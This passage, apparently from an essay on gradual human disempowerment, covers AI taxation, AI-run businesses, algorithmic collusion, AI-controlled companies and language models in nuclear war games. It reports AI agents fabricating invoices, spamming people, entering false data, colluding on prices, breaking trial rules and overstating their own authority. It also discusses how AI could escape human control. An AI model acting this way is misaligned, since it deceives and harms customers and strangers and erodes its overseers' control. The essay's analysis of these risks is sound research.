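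(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum falls from about 46% of output to under 10% as capital's share rises from 40% to 90%.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider two stages. In the first, machines replace much human work but people remain the main consumers, so governments could rely mainly on taxing what people buy. *The future of tax policy*, their summary of the work, recommends distinguishing AI services sold to final users from AI used as productive capital. In the second stage, AI systems also consume a growing share of resources, so a tax on human consumption may no longer raise enough revenue.

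In their two-stage model, Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing independent AI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake. Suppose machines own 100 units of wealth, which grows by 10% a year. A government that took all 10 units of growth every year would collect 10 a year forever. If it took only 2% of the machines' wealth each year, it would start with 2 units but collect about 94 a year after 50 years. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best rate depends on how much people value the future compared with the present. It should surely also depend on whether people expect to be able to collect the tax in 50 years, since keeping taxes low at first would be a mistake if the machines later became too powerful to tax.

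A token tax is a more immediate proposal. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies count when they bill for their models. With a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer lived, so countries without AI companies of their own would benefit too. The companies that provide computing power would check the bills, since AI companies might under-report the tokens they sold.

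The proposal has several weaknesses. Companies could run models on their own hardware, where nobody would bill them for tokens, and the United States might retaliate, as it threatened to when European countries taxed digital services. The tax would also exempt services that businesses sell to each other. This avoids taxing the same product several times, but a production web whose firms traded only with each other would pay nothing. The proposal is explicitly meant for the first stage, when people are still the final customers.

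Trammell's essay favours a progressive tax on capital itself, coordinated between countries. Without coordination, owners would move their investments to avoid the tax, and faster growth would let them do so sooner. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. The second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. Land cannot move, but the essay puts natural resources at only about 5% of world income, which limits how much a tax on them could raise.

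Davidson suggests using taxes on AI to give everyone capital. By law, people would have to invest it and could spend only the returns. This would protect them from wasting their capital and make them less dependent on yearly payments from the state. But if someone spent all the returns, their capital would stay the same size, so after total wealth grew 10,000-fold, their share would be a ten-thousandth of what it was. The law would also have to make people reinvest a large part of the returns to preserve their influence as well as their income.

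### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test Critch's worry about returns by comparing similar companies with and without human approval of major decisions. They would have to follow the companies for years and count the cost of mistakes and fraud, because a company without checks might look very profitable until something went badly wrong. A lasting gap in returns of two percentage points would be strong evidence for Critch. If the gap disappeared once those costs were included, owners could keep their checks without falling behind.

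Economists could also test Millidge's argument by estimating each year what share of newly created wealth went to people who had invested broadly in the existing economy. If that share stayed near 99% as AI spread, his argument would have little force. If it fell below half, people who relied on ordinary pension funds should worry. Economists would also have to record whether the rest went to other humans or to machines.

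Whether competition would strip humans of wealth depends heavily on the law. If courts or legislatures allowed AI systems to own property and keep their earnings, Davidson's claim that all capital income goes to humans would no longer hold. A ban would not guarantee that humans controlled the wealth they owned, because an AI could control a fortune through a company whose human owner signed whatever it proposed. Investigators could check whether such owners could withdraw the money and spend it against the AI's advice.

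The risk of expropriation is the hardest to test in advance, because no country has yet been able to do without its people's work.

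## What machine-run firms and automated markets have done so far

No company has run without people for long, though several research groups have tried to run one. Machines already do a lot of the work in companies, so it matters whether a figure for automation counts tasks or decisions. If a manager asks for a new booking page and an AI writes all the code, the AI has done the whole task, but the manager decided that the company needed the page and can still throw it away.

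Most statistics about AI count tasks, so the best evidence about machine decisions comes from small experiments in which an AI runs a business and from markets where software sets prices or trades without human approval.

### An office shop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on real businesses, opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom and put a version of Claude, named Claudius, in charge. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit from popular products, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The first phase lasted a month and lost money. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* lists mispriced goods, a made-up payment account and tungsten cubes that Claudius sold at a loss.

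Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a much better second phase, with newer models and additional shops in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures, so that it checked costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. A human also checked every purchase, because Anthropic never gave Claudius a way to pay. Critch expects checks like these to put a firm behind its rivals. Here profits rose with the checks in place, although the customers were Anthropic's own staff and no rival was trying to undercut the shop.

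Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, to stop it giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic says both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots, which is a practical problem for any plan in which one AI supervises another.

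People had to intervene several times. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to supply onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius also announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's staff had to give the job back to Cash. *Wall Street Journal* reporters, whom Anthropic had invited to test the system, talked their machine into giving away all its stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

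By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thought that humans could not run the vending machine much better than AI. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that the machine had done so well that it became a bit boring. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he also said that the agents do worse as the business gets more complicated.

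### A store and a café

Andon Labs' larger businesses support what he said. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that an agent named Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves.

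Petersson says these businesses have no human decision-makers. That is true of the store's daily operations, but Luna overstated its position when it told Sherwood News that it owned the store. Andon Labs legally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and promises that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after it was reminded of a policy it had written and forgotten (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). In September the store was still losing money, though its staff were happy (Schäfer, *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*).

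An AI agent called Mona has run a café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026. It arranged electricity, internet and a permit for outdoor seating, and the café passed a Swedish labour inspection. But within about a month it had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory, since old orders dropped out of it and Mona bought the same things again.

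Setting up any café is expensive, so the early loss proves little, but the later figures are more damaging. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many days the bill for running the AI matched or exceeded the café's takings. Barnett imagined an AI that owned itself and paid for its own hosting. Mona could not have paid for its hosting on those days, even without the expense of rent, wages and coffee beans.

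### From a simulated year to 77 real hours

AI agents do far better in simulations. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has each model run a simulated vending business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on a September 2026 leaderboard, with an average of about $15,500 over five runs. The simulation includes dishonest suppliers and other disruptions, but its designers had to decide in advance what could go wrong.

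Andon Labs then tested models in the real economy with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each invented and ran five businesses. All 15 businesses lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they launched on November 30 and ran for 77 hours, each with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a website.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
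|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra had the smallest loss because it was the least active. It interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away customers it could have served. It also asked for human help 21 times, although the rules didn't allow any.

Claude came closer to running a business than its loss suggests. It spent about $1,710 to earn $698, mostly from permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have earned roughly $1,640, nearly enough to break even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fill. This estimate excludes the cost of computing, which Andon Labs did not publish. The trial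 also lasted only three days, in the run-up to Christmas, and few human founders make a profit in their first week.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier trial that went much worse. Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each, told them to make as much money as possible, and left them running for 72 hours. They earned nothing and cost almost $3,200, mostly for computing. When email providers blocked one model, Qwen 3.8, for sending too many messages, it invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and spammed them. Another model was inactive for over 40 hours. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and shut down the accounts. Starting with a working product did not help much. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, a model took over a phone app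 for 24 hours, gained five users and no new revenue, and lost $447.

Alexander predicted that a machine-run firm would have only the scruples someone had programmed into it. Bottleneck Labs' instruction contained none, and some models acted unscrupulously. But models differ in the scruples they acquire from training. In Andon Labs' trial, Gemini twice entered invented birth dates in sign-up forms, while Claude refused to enter a false one. This supports Christiano's view that a system's alignment matters at least as much as the competitive pressure it faces.

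### Twenty minutes in May 2010

Trading firms gave software much more freedom long before language models existed. On May 6, 2010, US share prices, already down about 4% for the day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The two regulators responsible, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, explained this "Flash Crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* roughly as follows:

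1. A fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, bets on the level of the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to get rid of them.
3. Few other buyers were left, so these traders' programs passed contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
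4. All this trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.
5. Other firms' systems stopped trading because prices were moving too quickly. Some shares were left with almost no real buyers and changed hands for a penny.

If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If traders then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, it would aim to sell 1,800, even though no new buyers had appeared. Each program did what its owner had set it to do. The fund company had once taken more than five hours to make a sale of similar size, with people placing some of the orders by hand.

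Fake orders from Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, also added to the pressure on prices that day. He later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market with such orders. Economists still disagree about how much each cause contributed.

The fall in the futures ended after the exchange's own software stopped trading for five seconds. Regulators then added halts for individual shares and, from 2013, price bands. If a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. Regulators also tightened the rule for the whole market, so all trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020. On August 24, 2015, however, exchanges halted individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made some funds harder to price.

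The Flash Crash is evidence for Critch's idea that a process can go wrong without any one participant being to blame, but much weaker evidence that such a process would be permanent. A stock market can close for 15 minutes because hardly anybody needs to trade shares in that time. A production web that supplied people's food and electricity would be far harder to pause.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

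Pricing software can cause a slower kind of harm. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing firms whose software learned prices by trial and error. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. The economists measured the result with this fraction:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

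Here π is the firms' average profit, π_N is what they would earn under ordinary competition, and π_M is what they would earn if they set prices together as a monopoly. If competition would give them $100 and monopoly $200, a Δ of 0.85 means they earn $185. Δ was typically between 0.7 and 0.9 with two firms, and lower but still above 0.5 with four. The programs had learned to punish price cuts. With two firms, if one program lowered its price, the other did too for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

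The programs needed about 850,000 rounds of practice on average. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need 97 years, so critics doubted that this could happen in a real market. A company could train its software in a simulation first, but its rivals might not behave like the simulated ones.

Evidence from real petrol stations adds to the worry. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software but did not rise if only one did, according to the 2020 version of the study. The economists had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted it, so they may have misclassified some.

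Language models need much less practice to arrive at high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms. The instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but the models soon settled on prices well above the competitive level. Their written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. When the instructions reminded the models that lower prices usually bring more sales, prices fell but stayed above the competitive level. A seller could therefore raise prices with a harmless-looking change of wording. Models may also collude openly. According to the news tracker Distill Intelligence, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its simulated vending runs.

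American price-fixing law generally requires an agreement, which is hard to find when two programs only react to each other. The research also partly answers Christiano's question of why automated firms would cooperate better than people do, since they can coordinate on a goal as simple as a high price without negotiating. But the extra money went to the firms' owners, so these studies show how customers could lose out, not how owners would lose control.

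### What companies handed over in 2026

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on the company's securities filing. That figure mostly measures tasks, since engineers still direct and review the work, though they now do less of it line by line. Claude also led an estimated 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, which comes closer to measuring decisions, but that estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

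Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The two companies measure different things, so their figures cannot be used to judge which has delegated more. DeepMind's example shows that a company can automate most of the work of writing code while keeping people involved in most changes. The roughly 12% of changes made without that involvement deserve the most attention, though some may be trivial.

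Most businesses are much further behind. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. That share counts a florist who uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as a bank that lets software approve loans. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global sees no financial payoff outside the technology industry. If he is right, ordinary companies that automate first are not pulling ahead, so the others are not yet under the pressure that Critch describes. But the payoff and the pressure may only be delayed, as the payoff from electric motors was.

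Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. The International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that this year could be the first below half since records began in 1929. Kulveit and colleagues would expect such a decline, but the share had been drifting down for decades before language models existed. It also leaves out the earnings of self-employed people, and the rest of the income includes taxes and the wear on machines as well as profits. The figure doesn't show how much of the latest fall is due to AI or who makes decisions.

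The models' limited competence may be holding many companies back. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models were bad at picking out the important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. Such failures of judgement matter more for a manager than for an assistant. But Epoch AI does unusual research, and a model that falls short there might still be able to reorder stock for a shop.

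### Whether a company needs any people in law

A company is already a legal person, so an AI that controlled one could own property and sign contracts through it without having any rights of its own. The law professor Shawn Bayern described in 2014 how to set one up:

1. Someone founds a limited liability company (LLC), whose members can write most of its internal rules.
2. The founder writes an operating agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions.
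3. The founder resigns, and the company has no members left.

Many US states base their LLC laws on a model law under which an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern thinks the founder can avoid this through the LLC's operating agreement. Two LLCs could also own each other, so that each has a member but no human members. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that legislators never intended to allow such arrangements and that courts would reject them, but no court has settled the question.

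Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, thought Bayern was right and found that alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argues that such companies would do best in crime, because there would be nobody to arrest. A government that banned them would struggle to find them, because it often does not know who controls the companies it registers. They could also move their registration somewhere more permissive, and some governments would welcome the fees. His point about finding them became stronger in 2025, when the US Treasury exempted American companies from a rule that would have made them report their real owners.

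*How to Count AIs* proposes an "A-corp", a company that AIs would run but identifiable humans would have to own. Any act on the company's behalf would need a digital certificate. The owner would give this certificate to an AI manager, which could share it in part with other AIs. Courts could then trace a fraud to the company and its owners, and seize the company's money. AIs cannot serve as directors of ordinary corporations in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, because the state requires directors to be natural persons.

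The proposal would keep ownership with people but do little to keep them in control. Its designers expect badly organised A-corps to waste their money and fail, leaving survivors that pursue consistent goals. They expect those goals to be mostly the AI managers', which may differ from the owners'. An owner could end up responsible for a company that no longer did what they wanted.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI from serving as a company director. These laws would block the rights that Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs directly. They would do much less to stop Bayern's method, in which the company is the legal person and the AI doesn't need to be one. Critch and Tsimerman's disaster scenario depends on governments making robots legal persons, but if Bayern is right, a founder might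 be able to put an AI in control of a company without that step, by using a well-drafted agreement.

For now, it is mostly small obstacles that keep machines from running businesses without people. Banks must check who their customers are, websites require a birth date, and somebody has to accept the terms of service, which Astra refused to accept for its businesses. Andon Labs arranged the bank accounts for the businesses in its trial.

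### Which positions the evidence helps

Some findings help more than one position, and a finding about today's models may not hold for the next ones.

| Finding | Position it favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run businesses lose money and need rescuing | Keeping final decisions with humans | Strongly for now, weakly for later, since the office shop improved within months |
| Some models cheat where others refuse | A handoff only to aligned systems | Moderately, but it is also a strong reason not to hand over yet |
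| No AI-run business in the 2026 trials covered its costs | Against Barnett's expectation that AIs will earn their own way | Weakly, because the trials were small and mostly short |
| Trading programs crashed a market together | Fear of competition between machine-run firms | Moderately on the mechanism, weakly on whether the harm would last |
| Pricing software raises prices without an agreement | Fear of competition between machine-run firms | Moderately for harm to customers, hardly at all for owners losing control |
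| Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months | Gradual disempowerment | Moderately on speed, weakly on control, since people still supervise |
| Labour's share of US income fell below half | Gradual disempowerment | Weakly, because the decline began long before |
| A company may be able to exist without human members | Fear of competition between machine-run firms | Weakly until somebody tries it and a court allows it |

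The first finding will probably go out of date soonest. If an AI-run business paid for its own computing and staff for a year in a competitive market, without being rescued, AI incompetence would no longer be a good reason to expect people to stay in charge of similar businesses. Defenders of human decision-making would then have to rely on legitimacy and the right to contest decisions. Far fewer people care about those when they buy a coffee than when a benefits agency stops their payments.

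## What changes when military decisions are delegated

Military mistakes are often harder to reverse than commercial ones. If an AI manager orders too many rubber gloves for a café, the owner can return them or stop using the AI. In 2003, a Patriot crew that had lost track of its own launchers killed a Navy pilot. Weapons can also act too fast for people to correct them. An exchange could pause trading during the Flash Crash, but no similar institution can pause the fighting between two armies.

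People's ability to reverse their other decisions also depends on who controls armed force. If a machine-run company ignores its shareholders, they can go to court, and if it ignores the court, the police can seize its bank accounts and buildings. Every legal check on a company ultimately depends on armed people who will enforce it. If machines did the enforcing, and they or their commander refused to give up control, nobody would be left to enforce the law against them. A country that delegated too much of its economy could still recover, as long as it had not also delegated too much of its army.

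Armies still have good reasons to delegate some decisions sooner than companies do. If a missile defense crew insists on approving every shot at an incoming salvo, it may fire too slowly to save the city it defends, and a country that loses a war can lose control of its future to its enemy. So the case for limiting delegation early depends on which decisions an army would delegate.

### Four decisions an army can hand over

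Machines already do much of the work of finding targets. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) describes Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, which analyses drone images and video and can pick out potential targets by itself. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, reported that a software system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. Abraham's sources put the error rate at about 10%, which would mean some 3,700 people were marked by mistake. The Israeli army denied that software identified militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

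Some weapons fire without anyone approving the particular target. The Patriot air-defence system can do this in automatic mode, as can the guns many warships carry against incoming missiles. The Israeli Harpy, a drone with a warhead, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. These weapons attack machines with recognisable signals. People are harder to classify, because a soldier who is trying to surrender may look much like one who isn't. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that one had killed anybody on its own.

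Campaign planning means deciding where to send forces, what to attack first and when to stop. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a programme to give planners at the Indo-Pacific and European commands AI tools for drafting and comparing plans. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a hypothetical staff officer who gives a language model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. People still choose the plan, but Rivera and colleagues warn that commanders may come to approve such advice with hardly any thought, as research on automation bias would suggest, which would leave the campaign's decisions to the software.

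Nuclear warning is partly automatic. Satellites and radars detect launches and computers work out where the missiles will land, but launching nuclear weapons still requires people. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came closer to automating retaliation. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system but chose one called Perimeter, which left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

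| Decision | What one mistake can cost | Time to correct it | Could delegating it stop people from taking back control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets | The people in one building, and again each time the error recurs | Minutes to days, if somebody checks | Hardly, while people decide whether to fire |
| Releasing weapons | An aircraft or a crowd | Seconds | Yes, once a force can fight without soldiers |
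| Planning campaigns | A battle or a war | Days or weeks | Slowly, as staff officers lose the skill |
| Nuclear warning and launch | Cities | Minutes | There might be nobody left to try |

Most public argument is about the decision to release weapons. Planning probably deserves more attention than it gets, because the plan determines which weapons anyone will release. Planning also leaves so much time for review that an army could hand it over to machines without noticing.

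### The flash war

A country deters attacks better when its retaliation looks certain, and a machine may look more certain to retaliate than a frightened president. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more believable because it leaves people less control.

Critch imagined where this could lead in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Countries A and B each build AI to watch other countries' arsenals, and each wants the other to know that an attack would bring annihilation. In one version, both countries set their systems to retaliate automatically. Country A's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In the other version, human teams watch the output and have public orders to retaliate if it shows an attack. The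 malfunction misleads one team into retaliating as ordered, and the war again kills everyone.

The human check fails in the second version because the team has no other source of information and no permission to doubt. Stanislav Petrov had a little other information and some freedom to doubt. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were incoming, and Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said that colleagues whose training was more strictly military might have passed the alarm on.

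Critch thinks deterrence itself leads to both versions. Better sensors would make such accidents rarer, but each country would still be one accident away from war. He thinks a slow war would give people more chances to make peace, but it could also kill everyone if both sides reluctantly kept building more robots to hunt each other's citizens.

In the discussion below the post, a commenter answered Shulman's argument about honest AI advisers with a flash war in which nobody is disloyal or knowingly reckless:

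1. Leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe to be very good at them.
2. The systems mean well but are bad at strategy, and they make hair-trigger commitments to retaliate.
3. They tell the leaders about these commitments and sincerely persuade them that the policy won't end in catastrophe.
4. Something triggers the commitments. The fighting moves too fast for the leaders to step in, or they decide that the machines are still their best hope.
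5. The war continues until humanity is extinct or cannot recover.

Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems, or that they would need to. He expected any AI that a country trusted with nuclear launch to be at least decent at forecasting the risk. If bargaining between these AIs ended in mutual destruction, they should have given a realistic probability of it beforehand.

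The commenter was less confident in the leaders, who might see a system excel at many other tasks and assume it was just as good at this one, especially if they felt pressure to deploy it before a rival did. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Leaders who could switch the machines off might also not dare to do so during a war. Another participant took comfort from the many nuclear near misses of the Cold War, which suggested to him that some strong force works against the worst outcome. Payne is more cautious, because the record covers only about 80 years and the taboo on nuclear weapons might break under a pressure that nobody has yet seen.

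Shulman's reply is a good answer to the commenter's story, because a government that had tested a system for years should notice that it forecast badly. But a good forecast would not necessarily prevent a flash war. Suppose two countries each have a warning system that would retaliate by mistake once in 1,000 years on average. The combined risk would be about 0.2% a year. Both governments might know this and accept it, because each believes that dropping its threat would invite an attack. Over 50 years, the chance of an accidental war would be nearly 10%, even though nobody had been incompetent or deceived. Shulman himself allowed that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

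Committing to retaliate on a warning is therefore dangerous even with excellent AI. A country can keep most of its deterrent without this commitment if some of its weapons, such as those on submarines at sea, would survive a first strike. Its leaders can then wait to find out what happened before deciding whether to retaliate.

### What language models do in war games

Several researchers have tested how language models behave as national leaders. In the best-known early experiment, Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model each govern an invented country for 14 simulated days. The copies chose among 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tried five models in three opening situations and ran each combination ten times. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most 0.21% of their actions, and a version of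 GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7%. One of that version's explanations ended, "We have it! Let's use it." All five models tended to build up their armed forces, even when no conflict had started.

Elbaum and Panter replied that users could prevent much of this. They replayed the peaceful opening with a small model from the French company Mistral, ten times per setting. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Telling it to consider ways to de-escalate cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. The result is encouraging for careful users, but it means that safety depends on a short instruction that hurried staff could leave out.

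Payne, of King's College London, tested newer models in a harder game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland in 76%. After one side made a nuclear move (an alert or anything more severe), the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor gesture to surrender.

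All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, but the game's rule for random accidents escalated it to all-out war. Only the player who had the accident knew it was one, much as in Critch's story.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of those without a deadline and in all of those with one. An army that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it very restrained. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because he wrote them together.

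Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked single multiple-choice questions instead. Eight models answered 9,514 prompts five times each, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but an actual strike in under 2%. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. More than half of the team works at Scale AI, which has built military planning software for the US government, though these results do little to promote such software.

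Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a game where launching guaranteed victory because only their side had nuclear weapons. Five of them launched in most runs whatever the circumstances, even when their side was about to win anyway. For others, the launch rate depended on the language of the prompt. In an evenly balanced game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of 30 runs in English and 17% of 30 runs in Japanese. Its reasoning in Japanese often included the moral harm of a launch, which the prompt had not mentioned.

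GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments:

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Play a long crisis against another model | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move against an enemy that cannot retaliate | 93% to 100% of runs |

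These percentages count different things, but they vary too much for any one of them to be treated as the model's "real" launch rate. The experiments show that a model's restraint can disappear with a deadline, a change of language or a second try, but they cannot predict how often a system in a real headquarters would recommend a strike. This is because the games reward winning, nobody dies in them, and a model may treat them as fiction. Comparisons with people are also scarce. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, though a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

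Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues worry more about models that shape the options leaders see. If a model that advises a president routinely lists a nuclear threat among the reasonable choices, the president may come to regard such threats as normal, even while making every decision personally.

### Soldiers who refuse

A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs people to do the shooting. This need is part of the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it would end if machines could do the shooting instead.

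Soldiers who refused orders have sometimes brought down governments. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers obeyed an order to shoot at demonstrators and killed dozens. The next day, some of the same soldiers mutinied, other regiments joined them, and the tsar abdicated within a week. In Moscow in August 1991, members of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after three days.

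Obedience is at least as common. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, other officers took his troops into the city, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion that received orders in July 1942 to kill the Jews of Józefów, in Poland. The commander told his roughly 500 men that the older ones could step aside if they did not feel up to it. About a dozen men did so at first, and the battalion shot some 1,500 people.

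One general's refusal achieved little in Beijing because the government could replace him. Soldiers seem to restrain a ruler mainly when many of them refuse together, which is most likely when they sympathise with the people they face and think the regime may fall. Rulers know this and choose troops who are less likely to refuse. Syria's government lost many soldiers to desertion after 2011, but it survived for another 13 years with the help of loyal units and foreign allies.

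Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is a weaker check on a ruler than the idea of a citizen army suggests, but automation could still remove much of it. Suppose a crackdown takes 10,000 soldiers and fails if 1,000 of them refuse. The ruler needs more than 9,000 people willing to shoot. If 50 technicians could do the same job with drones, the ruler would need only those 50 and could pick each one for loyalty. The check would therefore fade long before the army was fully automated.

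Delegation could also have benefits. Soldiers carry out coups and sometimes kill civilians out of fear or revenge. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might obey the laws of war better than people do. That would help in a war between states, but it would do little for citizens whose own government had written the machines' orders, unless the machines could also refuse them.

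### Machines that refuse

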